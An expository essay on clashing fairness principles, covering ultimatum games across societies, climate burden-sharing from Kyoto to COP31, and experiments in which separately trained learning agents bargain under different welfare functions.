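A Machiguenga proposer dividing $100 could expect to earn less by making the customary offer of $15 to a Hadza responder than to another Machiguenga. Machiguenga responders refused one in ten offers of 20% or less, so at home the proposer could expect to keep $85 about 90% of the time, or $76.50 on average. Hadza responders refused nine of 21 such offers. At that rate, a Hadza responder would accept the $15 about 57% of the time, and the proposer would average $48.57.

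An offer of $40 would be better for both. The Hadza refused only 4 of the 34 offers above 20%, so at that rate the proposer would average about $53 and the responder about $35, instead of the $8.57 that the responder could expect from the lower offer. A proposer can make this mistake without being greedy, because an offer that is cautious enough in one society can be too low in another. Henrich and colleagues found that proposers in several societies seemed to have a good idea of the highest offer that local responders might refuse, and offered slightly more. Among the Machiguenga, even on the most pessimistic reading of the refusals, the most profitable offer was 25%, just below the average offer of 26%.

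No Machiguenga has played a Hadza in these experiments, and the refusal rates come from small samples that combine different low offers. The closest case comes from Conambo in Ecuador, where the anthropologist John Patton paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so about half the pairs should have been mixed. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, although both faced the same pool of responders. Yet responders refused only two of the 29 offers.

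Different customs about what to offer did little harm in Conambo because responders from both groups would accept almost any offer. The two groups also interact and intermarry often, so they may have learned to tolerate each other's offers. The result is encouraging for neighbours, but 29 games are too few to rule out a moderate increase in failures, and the result is weak evidence about groups with no shared history.

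Broader research on intercultural play is less encouraging. Torges cites a 2011 review by Matsumoto and Hwang, in which a few studies found no difference between play within and across cultures, but most found less cooperation and more competition across cultures. He considers this weak evidence that incompatible norms are the cause, because the studies don't seem to have controlled carefully for distrust of strangers. People who expect an outsider to cheat them may compete harder even if both sides have the same idea of fairness.

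Patton's anonymous pairing avoids much of this problem, since players couldn't treat a partner differently without knowing who it was. A larger experiment could pair people from distant societies anonymously, then repeat the game after telling each player where the other comes from. Failures in the anonymous games would show how often mismatched customs prevent agreement without distrust. Telling players about each other might cause more failures by arousing suspicion, or prevent some by warning a proposer that the usual offer won't be enough.

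## Climate negotiations as a clash of fairness principles

Since the early 1990s, governments have argued in public about how to divide the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Their proposals and position papers make this the best-documented real dispute over fairness principles. Most countries would gain if the world emitted less, but each would rather the others made the cuts. They meet every year at a conference of the parties (COP), where decisions need consensus, so a few objectors can block a text.

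The 1992 UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase justifies asking more of some countries than of others, but doesn't settle how much more.

### What each principle would cost

Four principles come up most often:

- Historical responsibility: countries pay in proportion to their past emissions.
- Ability to pay: countries pay in proportion to their national income.
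- Equal emissions per person: each country gets permits to emit in proportion to its population.
- Keeping current shares: every country cuts by the same percentage, so today's largest emitters keep the most permits. Critics and supporters alike call this "grandfathering".

*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) compares what such principles would cost the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China. It assumes that the world emits 15% less in 2020 than forecast and that countries can trade permits at $80 per tonne of carbon. Cuts then happen wherever they are cheapest, at a total cost of about $53 billion, and the principle determines only how that cost is divided.

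The table applies their formulas to the data in an earlier version of the study, *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*. It shows each party's cost in 2020, in billions of dollars at 2000 prices.

| Principle | EU | United States | Russia | G77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 52.8 | 121.1 | 26.8 | gain of 196.7 |
| Responsibility for emissions since 1860 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
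| Responsibility for current emissions | 7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 25.8 |
| Ability to pay | 8.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 26.1 |
| Keeping current shares | 10.1 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 19.4 |

The United States is forecast to have 4.5% of the world's people, so equal emissions per person would give it permits for 373 million tonnes of carbon. After making its own cheapest cuts, it would still emit 1,765 million tonnes and have to buy permits for the difference, for about $111 billion. If countries kept their current shares of emissions, its permits would cover 1,728 million tonnes and it would spend about $3 billion on extra ones.

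For the G77 and China, the best and worst principles in the table differ by $223 billion, about four times the cost of the cuts. The figures also depend on forecasts. Ability to pay is the cheapest principle for the United States only because the forecasters expected developing economies to grow quickly.

### Shared principles, rival yardsticks

Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments proposed many ways of sharing the burden. Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal examined 17 of them in *Burden Differentiation* (2000) and developed the analysis in *Burden Sharing and Fairness Principles in International Climate Policy* (2002). At least ten proposals appealed to responsibility for emissions, at least eight to ability to pay and at least eight to need. Every proposal that appealed to ability to pay also appealed to responsibility. All three principles put most of the burden on wealthy industrialised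 countries.

The governments disagreed much more about how to measure responsibility and need. Japan, which uses energy efficiently, proposed measuring emissions per person and per unit of national income. Russia, the largest country in the world, joined Poland in proposing emissions per unit of territory. Iceland wanted credit for renewable energy, and Iran wanted to count dependence on fossil fuel income. Similarly, the teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania agreed to follow comparable districts but chose different ones.

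Parties that combine several measures still have to agree on how to weight them. Norway proposed a formula based on emissions per unit of income, income per person and emissions per person, each relative to the group's average. A country whose income per person is 50% above average and whose emissions per unit of income are 50% below average has emissions per person 25% below average. It would have to cut about 8% less than a country that was average on all three measures if the weights were equal, 50% more if only income per person counted, and 50% less if only emissions per unit of income counted.

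Ringius and colleagues assumed that governments act mainly, but not only, on self-interest, and that fairness is a soft constraint on what they can ask for. The proposals fit that view. Every government that asked for a low target justified it with a yardstick of fairness, but governments tended to propose yardsticks that suited them.

### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

The Kyoto negotiators haggled over a separate target for each developed country instead of adopting any of these formulas. The targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Union to a 10% increase for Iceland, and developing countries got no individual targets. To separate the two groups, the negotiators used the convention's Annex I, a list of developed countries drawn up in 1992. The United States never ratified the protocol. Lange and colleagues note that one of its main official reasons was that key developing countries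 did not have to participate meaningfully.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried to negotiate a successor that would cover both groups. They could not agree on a treaty, so a small group of leaders wrote a short accord, which the full conference took note of but did not adopt. Countries then submitted targets they had chosen themselves.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made that improvisation the normal procedure. Each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. According to an article from Climate Strategies, a research network, countries must set out why their contribution is "fair and ambitious", and every five years they jointly review collective progress "in light of equity". A government that believes in historical responsibility can therefore sign the same agreement as one that believes in ability to pay, without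 either accepting the other's principle.

Shortly before Paris, Underdal and Wei (2015) made a similar recommendation in *Distributive Fairness*. They thought a search for one best formula would probably fail, and that governments would do better to recognise a limited range of one another's interpretations of fairness as legitimate.

However, shares calculated under different principles need not add up to the total cost. Suppose each party in the table paid its share under the principle cheapest for it, leaving aside equal emissions per person. The EU would pay $7.0 billion, the United States $9.9 billion, Russia $1.7 billion, the G77 and China $13.9 billion, and the rest of the world about $6.2 billion. Every party could defend its contribution, but together they would pay only $38.7 billion, or 73% of the cost. If the G77 and China insisted on equal emissions per person, they would expect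 to receive far more than everyone else was offering to pay.

National targets are collectively insufficient for the Paris goals, according to *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025). *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) finds that many countries' pledges are too weak to be fair, and estimates that fair shares would imply international payments of $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion in 2030. Because this range is so wide, a government can usually find a respectable calculation to support a lower figure.

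Robiou du Pont and colleagues also criticise a common way of judging pledges, which starts from a country's present emissions and moves gradually towards a fair level. A country that has delayed cutting emissions gets a higher starting point, and it gains again each time analysts update the calculation. Current emission shares therefore influence the results even when nobody defends keeping them as a principle.

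It is harder to say how much the pledge system has lowered ambition. A binding formula might have required larger cuts, but Kyoto's binding targets covered only developed countries, and the largest of them, the United States, never ratified the treaty. The pledges fall short of the goal, but governments might have done even less if Paris had required them to agree on a formula.

### Money, a court opinion and two summits

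Pledges moved much of the dispute from emissions to finance. At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, developing countries sought $1.3 trillion a year. The conference agreed that developed countries would take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. It also called on everyone, including private investors, to work towards $1.3 trillion a year, but it didn't make anyone responsible for raising it. India objected to the decision after the presidency declared it adopted.

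The final text set no national shares of the $300 billion. Beynon (2023), in *Who Should Pay?*, had calculated shares of climate finance from historical emissions and income, using several measures and cut-off dates. The United States' share was at least 40% in nearly every scenario, which would be at least $120 billion of the Baku goal. Beynon also found a case for countries outside the traditional group of donors, such as China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, to provide 20–30%, or $60–90 billion.

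In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The court said that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges, which must reflect their highest possible ambition, and that a state that breaches its obligations may owe reparations. The opinion isn't binding and gives no formula for dividing the effort among states. It makes an obviously weak pledge harder to defend, but governments can still argue about which principle a fair pledge should follow.

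COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, again relied on voluntary measures. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) lists a voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels and a goal to triple finance for adaptation (preparing for the effects of climate change). According to WRI, a research organisation, countries did not commit to a plan for ending fossil fuel use because oil-producing states opposed it. The conference also launched a three-year dialogue on trade (C2ES, 2026).

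The next summit, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a draft "Antalya Pact" that reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C but did not explicitly call for a move away from fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion adaptation target.

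In *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance. One delegate accused the EU of hypocrisy for opposing fossil fuels while turning to African countries for gas.

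This collapse is a poor example of a clash over fairness alone. The decisive quarrel was about whether to name fossil fuels, and some vulnerable developing countries sided with the EU against other developing countries. Governments also agreed on 36 agenda items, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports, although several of the results were limited or procedural. They did not agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, and postponed that item to the next session.

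### Do governments believe in their principles?

Lange and colleagues tested whether governments favour the principles that cost them least. In 2004, they sent a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 replied. Respondents judged how strongly each party wanted a future agreement to reflect each principle. The table gives the percentage who answered "a high degree" or "a very high degree".

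| Principle | EU | United States | Russia | G77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 78.2% | 41.0% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Ability to pay | 55.7% | 29.8% | 52.8% | 65.5% |
| Keeping current shares | 50.9% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| Equal emissions per person | 40.1% | 35.7% | 31.4% | 59.5% |

The more a principle would cost the EU or Russia, the less respondents thought that party supported it, assuming the polluter-pays principle refers to current emissions. The American figures fit this pattern less well. Respondents thought the United States disliked equal emissions per person, which would cost it by far the most, but of the other three principles, they thought it supported the most expensive one most and the cheapest one least. The G77 and China would gain almost $200 billion from equal emissions per person, yet respondents ranked it only third among the bloc's preferences.

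Lange and colleagues found that respondents saw the EU, Russia and the United States as less supportive of fairness principles that would cost them more. This link was statistically strong for all three, but not for the G77 and China. The researchers suggest that respondents may have had historical emissions in mind, or may not have considered how quickly developing economies would grow. For the United States, the link seems to come entirely from the principle of equal emissions per person.

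The survey measured impressions of governments' positions. Only about 4% of respondents lived in the United States and 1% in Russia, so outsiders supplied nearly all the judgements about those two countries. If outsiders assume that a government favours whatever is cheapest for it, their answers will follow costs even where its actual position doesn't.

Their answers also depended on which side they were on, much as fairness judgements did in the lawsuit experiments. Among EU respondents, 97% thought material self-interest played an important part in the position of the G77 and China, compared with 75% of respondents from that bloc. For the EU's position, the figures were 52% among EU respondents and 71% among those from the G77 and China.

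In the bargaining model that Lange and colleagues set out in the earlier version, a party can gain by endorsing a principle that hurts it, provided the principle hurts powerful rivals more. A government's support for a costly principle therefore does not prove its sincerity. More than half of respondents thought the EU favoured exempting poor countries, although this would raise the EU's own costs. Exemptions would cost the United States and Russia even more, so the EU's support could be generous, strategic or both. This ambiguity arises only when at least three parties are bargaining, because with two, a principle that gives one side less always gives the other more.

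In *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010) used two simple online games to measure how much individual participants in international climate policy disliked unequal payoffs. The participants showed a considerable dislike of being ahead of others and a moderate dislike of being behind. The researchers found no significant differences between regions and concluded that national interests explain regional positions on climate better than different concerns for equity do.

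That conclusion goes somewhat further than the games can support. Two negotiators may dislike inequality equally and still disagree about whether to equalise emissions, costs or percentage cuts. Negotiators also follow instructions from their governments, so their personal preferences may have little influence on national positions.

*Fairness in the climate negotiations* (Tørstad and Sælen, 2017) counted governments' appeals to responsibility, capability and rights or needs in documents from the three years of negotiations before Paris, covering more than 160 parties. Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States appealed to capability in over 75% of their references to fairness. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia appealed mostly to responsibility.

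Whether a country appeared in Annex I was the best predictor of its position, ahead of historical emissions and capacity to pay. Self-interest could still explain this, because Annex I determined who had obligations under Kyoto, so developing countries gained from keeping the division and developed countries gained from ending it. But countries in the same group also coordinate their positions, so some may have adopted their allies' language.

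The documents also show that a principle's name can mislead. Lange and colleagues' respondents thought the United States gave little support to ability to pay, yet a decade later the country appealed overwhelmingly to capability. American policy may have changed, but the two terms also differ. Ability to pay suggests that rich countries should bear the cost, while capability can mean that every country able to act must do so, including China and India.

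Together, these studies give good evidence that interests influence which principles governments invoke, but much weaker evidence that governments are insincere. A government may choose a principle because it costs less and still employ negotiators who fully believe in it. None of the studies could put a country in another's position to see whether its principle would change.

### How the European Union agreed on a formula

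EU members faced a smaller version of the same problem before Kyoto, when they had to divide a joint target among themselves. The Dutch presidency asked researchers at Utrecht University for a method, which became known as the Triptych approach. As Ringius and colleagues describe it, the method treated three parts of each economy differently:

1. For electricity, it set minimum shares of renewable energy and limits on coal and oil, left nuclear power to national preference, and gave extra room to Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland.
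2. For energy-intensive industry, it assumed the same growth in production and the same improvement in efficiency everywhere.
3. For homes, transport, services, farming and light industry, it had emissions per person converge on a common level by a date such as 2030.

Members could accept the package without choosing one principle for everything. They bargained over the resulting numbers, and in 1998 settled on targets that ranged from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% increase for Portugal. Together these targets added up to the 8% cut the EU had promised at Kyoto. Later EU law put more weight on income per person. The current targets for 2030 require members to cut emissions in sectors such as transport, buildings and farming by 10% to 50% from 2005 levels.

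Ringius and colleagues point out that EU members were relatively alike in their economies, their responsibility for climate change and the cost of cutting emissions. Different principles therefore produced more similar results than they would worldwide. The members also had common institutions that could enforce a deal, and the EU budget already supported poorer regions. The example shows that governments can combine principles in a working formula, but it is weaker evidence that parties could do so if they differed widely and had no authority above them.

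### Free-riding and domestic politics

A and B both get nothing if they fail to divide their $100, but a country that refuses a climate deal still benefits from other countries' cuts. It therefore has a reason to hold out even if it considers its proposed share fair. A country may also abandon a share it has agreed to. Canada accepted an emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, then announced in 2011, when it was far from meeting that target, that it was leaving the protocol.

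Domestic politics can change a country's position while its fair share stays nearly the same under every principle. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, following changes of president. Its population, income and historical emissions changed far too little in those years to explain the reversals.

The total amount of effort may also be harder to agree on than its division. Underdal and Wei found that the choice of fairness principle affected Brazil and Russia much more than the other major parties they studied, but that costs rose steeply for everyone as the goal became more ambitious. If disagreement about fairness were the main obstacle, governments should find it easiest to agree where the principles give similar answers. Beynon's scenarios assigned the United States a large share of climate finance under almost every measure,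 yet it did not commit to paying that share.

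## Experiments with separately trained learning agents

Researchers can retrain a software agent on a different fairness principle, which they can't do with a government. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained agents on different principles using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. They trained the agents in pairs, then swapped the partners and measured how much cooperation remained.

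### Four games and two learning methods

Two of the games were social dilemmas, in which players can gain by cheating but have only one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems.

- Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds.
- Coin Game: a red and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. If both grab everything, each gains 1 from half the coins and loses 2 on a quarter of them, for an average of zero. Both do better by leaving the other's coins alone.
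- Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky: the players repeat the version with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky.
- Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game: two coins appear at once. The players can take the "Cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can take the "Disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one player gains more from it. A more equal arrangement lets the other player take the Disagreement coin from time to time.

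The last game combines both difficulties, since a player who takes the Disagreement coin may be cheating or may sincerely hold a different idea of fairness.

The first learning method was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats the other player as fixed. LOLA adds a correction for how the agent's policy changes what the other player will learn next, and how that change will affect the agent's own reward. LOLA has no built-in welfare function, so any idea of fairness in its behaviour emerges during training.

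The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, needs a welfare function from the start. Training produces a cooperative policy that maximises this function and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. During play, the agent compares the reward from the other player's actual move with the reward that a cooperative move would have brought. If it concludes that the other player is cheating, it switches to punishment for a while.

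Stastny and colleagues trained these agents on one of two welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds up the players' rewards. The inequity-averse function subtracts from that sum β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. If the gap is measured per round, Bach scores 5 − 3β on the inequity-averse function and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky scores higher when β exceeds one third.

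### Self-play, cross-play and the score

Self-play pairs agents that trained together, and cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Cross-play partners may have the same welfare function or different ones.

Scoring the results by a single welfare function would have taken sides in the dispute. Stastny and colleagues instead calculated, for each welfare function w in the experiment, how far the agents got from breakdown towards the best possible result, and kept the highest figure:

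score = largest value of [w(result) − w(breakdown)] / [w(best result) − w(breakdown)]

In Bach or Stravinsky, always meeting at Bach scores 1 because it is the best result for a utilitarian. Always meeting at Stravinsky also scores 1 if it is the best result under the inequity-averse function. Always missing each other scores 0, and meeting at Bach half the time and missing otherwise scores 0.5. The score measures waste and does not depend on who gained, so a pair can score 1 even if one agent gave way completely.

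In the two social dilemmas, agents usually kept cooperating when paired with partners from other training runs. In the two bargaining games, cross-play lowered scores slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

The LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky failed even though nobody had given them conflicting rules. Some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Each outcome was efficient for the pair that had learned it, but agents that had learned Bach failed to coordinate with agents that had learned Stravinsky. Two companies could therefore use the same algorithm on the same game and still produce incompatible agents by chance.

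The LOLA results in the bargaining Coin Game are much weaker evidence. Nearly all the runs learned something close to an egalitarian policy. The researchers labelled the ones slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and found little extra failure when agents from the two groups were paired. They also discarded some runs, such as those in which utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian outcome in Bach or Stravinsky. This was reasonable for a test that depends on knowing each agent's rule, but the results therefore describe only agents whose training worked as intended.

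### Checking for disagreement before punishing

The tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, nobody gains from a mismatch, so the agents did not interpret it as cheating and had no way to respond to it. In the bargaining Coin Game, agents punished some moves that followed another impartial rule because they mistook them for cheating.

Stastny and colleagues fixed both problems by giving the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The result is a norm-adaptive policy, one that can follow different division rules depending on how the other side behaves. It works as follows:

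1. Choose a welfare function from the set, at random or by preference, and play its cooperative policy.
2. If the other player departs from that policy, check whether it is following another acceptable welfare function.
3. If it is, choose again from the set and continue without punishing.
4. If it isn't, treat the departure as cheating and punish it.

The table gives cross-play scores in the bargaining Coin Game. The two players have different roles, so swapping their rules can change the score.

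| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian | Second player: inequity-averse | Second player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fixed agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 in the other. This is probably because, as with A and B's $100, claims clash only if each side holds the rule that favours it. When the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins that its utilitarian partner considers off limits, and the partner punishes it. With the rules swapped, that player's own rule entitles it to less, so it has no reason to take those coins and its partner has no reason to punish it.

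A utilitarian agent and an adaptive one scored 0.69 or 0.85, depending on their roles. If a coin toss assigned the roles, this pair would average 0.77, compared with 0.52 for two fixed agents with different ideas of fairness. Two adaptive agents scored 0.91, between the scores of two utilitarian agents (0.82) and two inequity-averse agents (0.95). Adaptive agents therefore recovered most of the score lost to disagreement, without agreeing on a rule in advance.

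### When the sets do not overlap

In Bach or Stravinsky, adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions didn't overlap. Choosing again can't help then, because every possible pair of choices is a mismatch.

Suppose A accepts the utilitarian and Nash rules for dividing the $100, while B accepts Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule. Even their closest claims, under Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, add up to $4.87 more than the $100. A compromise giving B $35.76 would be close to what both want, but no rule in either set produces it, and the algorithm can't create new rules.

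Agents can take many attempts to choose the same rule even when the sets of rules they accept overlap. If two agents accept the same two rules and both choose at random again after each mismatch, they match half the time and average one failed attempt. If each accepts five rules and they share only one, they match one time in 25 and average 24 failures. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents more often choose the rules their counterpart is likely to follow.

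Agreement takes longer if each agent favours its own side's rule. If two agents accept the same two rules but each chooses its own favourite 90% of the time, they match on only 18% of attempts. They average about 4.6 failures before agreeing, compared with one if each chose both rules equally often.

### The trade-off between robustness and exploitability

An adaptive agent keeps changing its rule until it matches its partner's. If the partner accepts only one rule, they can only settle on that one. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the first player accepts both concerts and its partner insists on Stravinsky, they will end up at Stravinsky, and the first player will get 2 instead of the 4 it would get at Bach.

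This weakness isn't specific to the algorithm. Stastny and colleagues derive it from a limit on how well two agents can do when they follow different rules, each of which would be an equilibrium if both followed it. Suppose the first player plays its part in the Bach equilibrium and the second plays its part in the Stravinsky equilibrium. The first player's best reply to a partner at Stravinsky is to go there too, for a payoff of 2, so insisting on Bach can't earn it more than 2. By the same reasoning, the second player can't get more than 1 from a partner at Bach. When each agent follows the rule it prefers, this gives:

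each agent's cross-play payoff ≤ its payoff if both followed the other agent's rule

The limits are therefore 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, and each player would get at least their limit at either concert.

Actual results can fall far below these limits. In a repeated game, each agent may treat the other's first departure from its rule as cheating and punish it forever. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policies that are optimal in self-play can leave both agents, from some point on, with no more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent.

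Now suppose the first player changes its policy to go to Stravinsky whenever the second insists. The second player then gets 2, above its limit of 1. But a second player that was previously content with Bach can now get 2 instead of 1 by insisting, so going to Bach together is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that does better than the limit with partners who follow other rules therefore gives its usual partners a reason to exploit it, even if the agents can communicate reliably. Yudkowsky's penalised acceptance avoids this problem by giving up some deals. The first player could accept Stravinsky slightly less than half the time, which would keep the second player's average below 1.

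### Does it pay to be flexible?

Stastny and colleagues argue that expanding the set of rules an agent accepts leaves both sides at least as well off, which gives principals a reason to make their agents flexible. This is true when the partner follows a fixed rule, but if the partner is flexible, an agent that insisted on its own rule would get its way.

The table shows the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky once the agents' choices have stabilised, assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. A stubborn agent always chooses the concert it prefers.

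| | Second player stubborn | Second player flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player stubborn | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First player flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each principal wants a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn and a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible. Choosing how flexible to make the agents is therefore another bargaining problem. Its two efficient equilibria give the same payoffs as the original concerts, so the principals face the same dispute again.

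If principals can't see each other's agents in advance, a flexible agent does better than a stubborn one only when more than a third of counterparts are stubborn. If principals kept adjusting to this incentive, the population could settle with a third of the agents on each side still stubborn. One meeting in nine would then end in breakdown, which is much better than constant failure.

### Limits of the 2021 experiments

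The researchers wrote the sets of acceptable rules by hand and programmed the procedure for switching between them. The agents didn't discover new rules or discuss the reasons for the ones they had. The experiments also used only two players and two welfare functions.

The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards during both training and play. Without this knowledge, an agent could confuse a cheat with a partner that follows a different fair rule. Stastny and colleagues point out that principals may have reasons to hide their preferences and may train their agents in different simulators. The rewards were also in common units, so the agents had no reason to dispute the exchange rate between rewards that utilitarian and inequity-averse rules require.

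### Later agents need less information

Recent methods rely less on knowing the opponent's rewards. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used reinforcement learning to find a learning rule instead of designing one. A network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to update the agent's policy after each match. Once trained, the network has no access to the opponent's rewards, policy or learning method. In tournaments covering five games, this agent had the highest average score, ahead of methods with access to more information.

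None of the five games was an asymmetric bargaining problem. The training method also contains a choice about fairness. When the agent trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their payoffs, which is a utilitarian objective. This does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the usual division rules all favour mutual cooperation. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, averaging would favour Bach, while crediting both copies with the smaller payoff would favour Stravinsky. Agents trained in these two ways could then clash even though neither developer had consciously chosen a division rule.

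Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with a method called Advantage Alignment. The method encourages moves that help the other player when the agent's recent results have been better than expected, and discourages them when results have been worse. It needs information about how well the other player is doing, but only during training.

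In one game, two players divide hats, books and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them. Both players claim items, and if their claims add up to more than is available, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. The table gives the average payoffs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Two agents that claim everything | 82.5 | 82.5 |
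| Advantage Alignment against one that claims everything | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator against one that claims everything | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment against an unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained agents cooperated with each other and lost very little to greedy opponents, though they took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues later trained new agents specifically against them in another game, and the new agents learned to cooperate instead of exploiting them. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

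These results show that an agent can resist cheating and still cooperate when both sides benefit from the same arrangement, but not that it can resolve a dispute over fairness. This is because each item should go to whoever values it more, and neither player has a lasting advantage. Excessive claims also can't cause a breakdown, since the game divides the items anyway. The researchers always paired learned agents from runs with the same random seed, so they didn't test whether two Advantage Alignment agents from different runs would cooperate.

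### Learning when to insist

Agents can also learn flexibility from varied experience instead of hand-written rules. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out that training partners usually follow one fixed convention each, so agents trained with them learn to defer to any partner, however poor its convention. The researchers added partners that could adapt to some conventions but not others. The resulting agents first tried to steer a partner towards a better convention and gave way if that failed.

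When some conventions were better than others, these agents earned 10–50% more than agents from earlier methods with adaptable partners, and up to 5% less with fixed ones. In a matching game of 20 rounds, they typically tested a fixed partner for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave in within three. Deferring could also cause failures, as when some pairs of agents in a simulated manufacturing task got stuck waiting for each other to commit.

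All the players in these games received the same reward, so an agent that steered its partner to a better convention helped both. In a bargaining problem, each agent would have a reason to steer towards the convention it preferred, and two agents that insisted before giving way could waste many rounds. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead trained agents with a single partner on a huge variety of tasks. The agents seemed to learn general norms that worked with new partners, including people, but these tasks were also purely cooperative.

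In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players have conflicting interests. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated opponents, without being told which was which. The agents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game.

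The agents' ability to adapt made them exploitable. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that knew who they were facing, or that trained without the random opponents, ended up defecting against each other.

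The experiment by Weis and colleagues suggests that exploitability can be a stage on the way to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that put pressure on each other can both end up at the same cooperative outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, one would push for Bach and the other for Stravinsky, and it's unclear whether the pressure would lead to a deal or a deadlock.

### How separate is separate training?

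In the 2021 cross-play tests, agents from different runs came from the same research team and largely the same code. Agents from different companies would also differ in many small engineering choices. To test whether such choices matter, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues built 22 versions of one coordination algorithm and kept the 11 that played well with themselves (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026). In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version.

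That makes laboratory cross-play a more credible model of a meeting between two companies' agents, at least for this algorithm and game. But Wolski and colleagues assumed that everyone had agreed on the algorithm and shared one reward, and companies with competing interests may not have agreed on either.

A 2024 contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), came closer to separate development. In it, 25 teams submitted agents for social situations such as haggling over prices and forming an alliance between villages. The agents faced unfamiliar partners and scored an average of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scenarios that required negotiation or following conventions lowered the expected score by 10–20 percentage points. All the teams had to use the same small language model,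 which is far weaker than current ones, so the score is a poor guide to what AI agents can do now.

The organisers also decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative, partly to avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's. That makes scoring practical, but it removes the question of whose idea of fairness should prevail. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test based on the board game Diplomacy, leaves that question open. In one version of the board, two players border the same neutral province, and everyone can disarm peacefully once one of the two has taken it. Either allocation is an efficient equilibrium, but each of the two players would rather have the province itself.

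## Whether language models agree on what is fair

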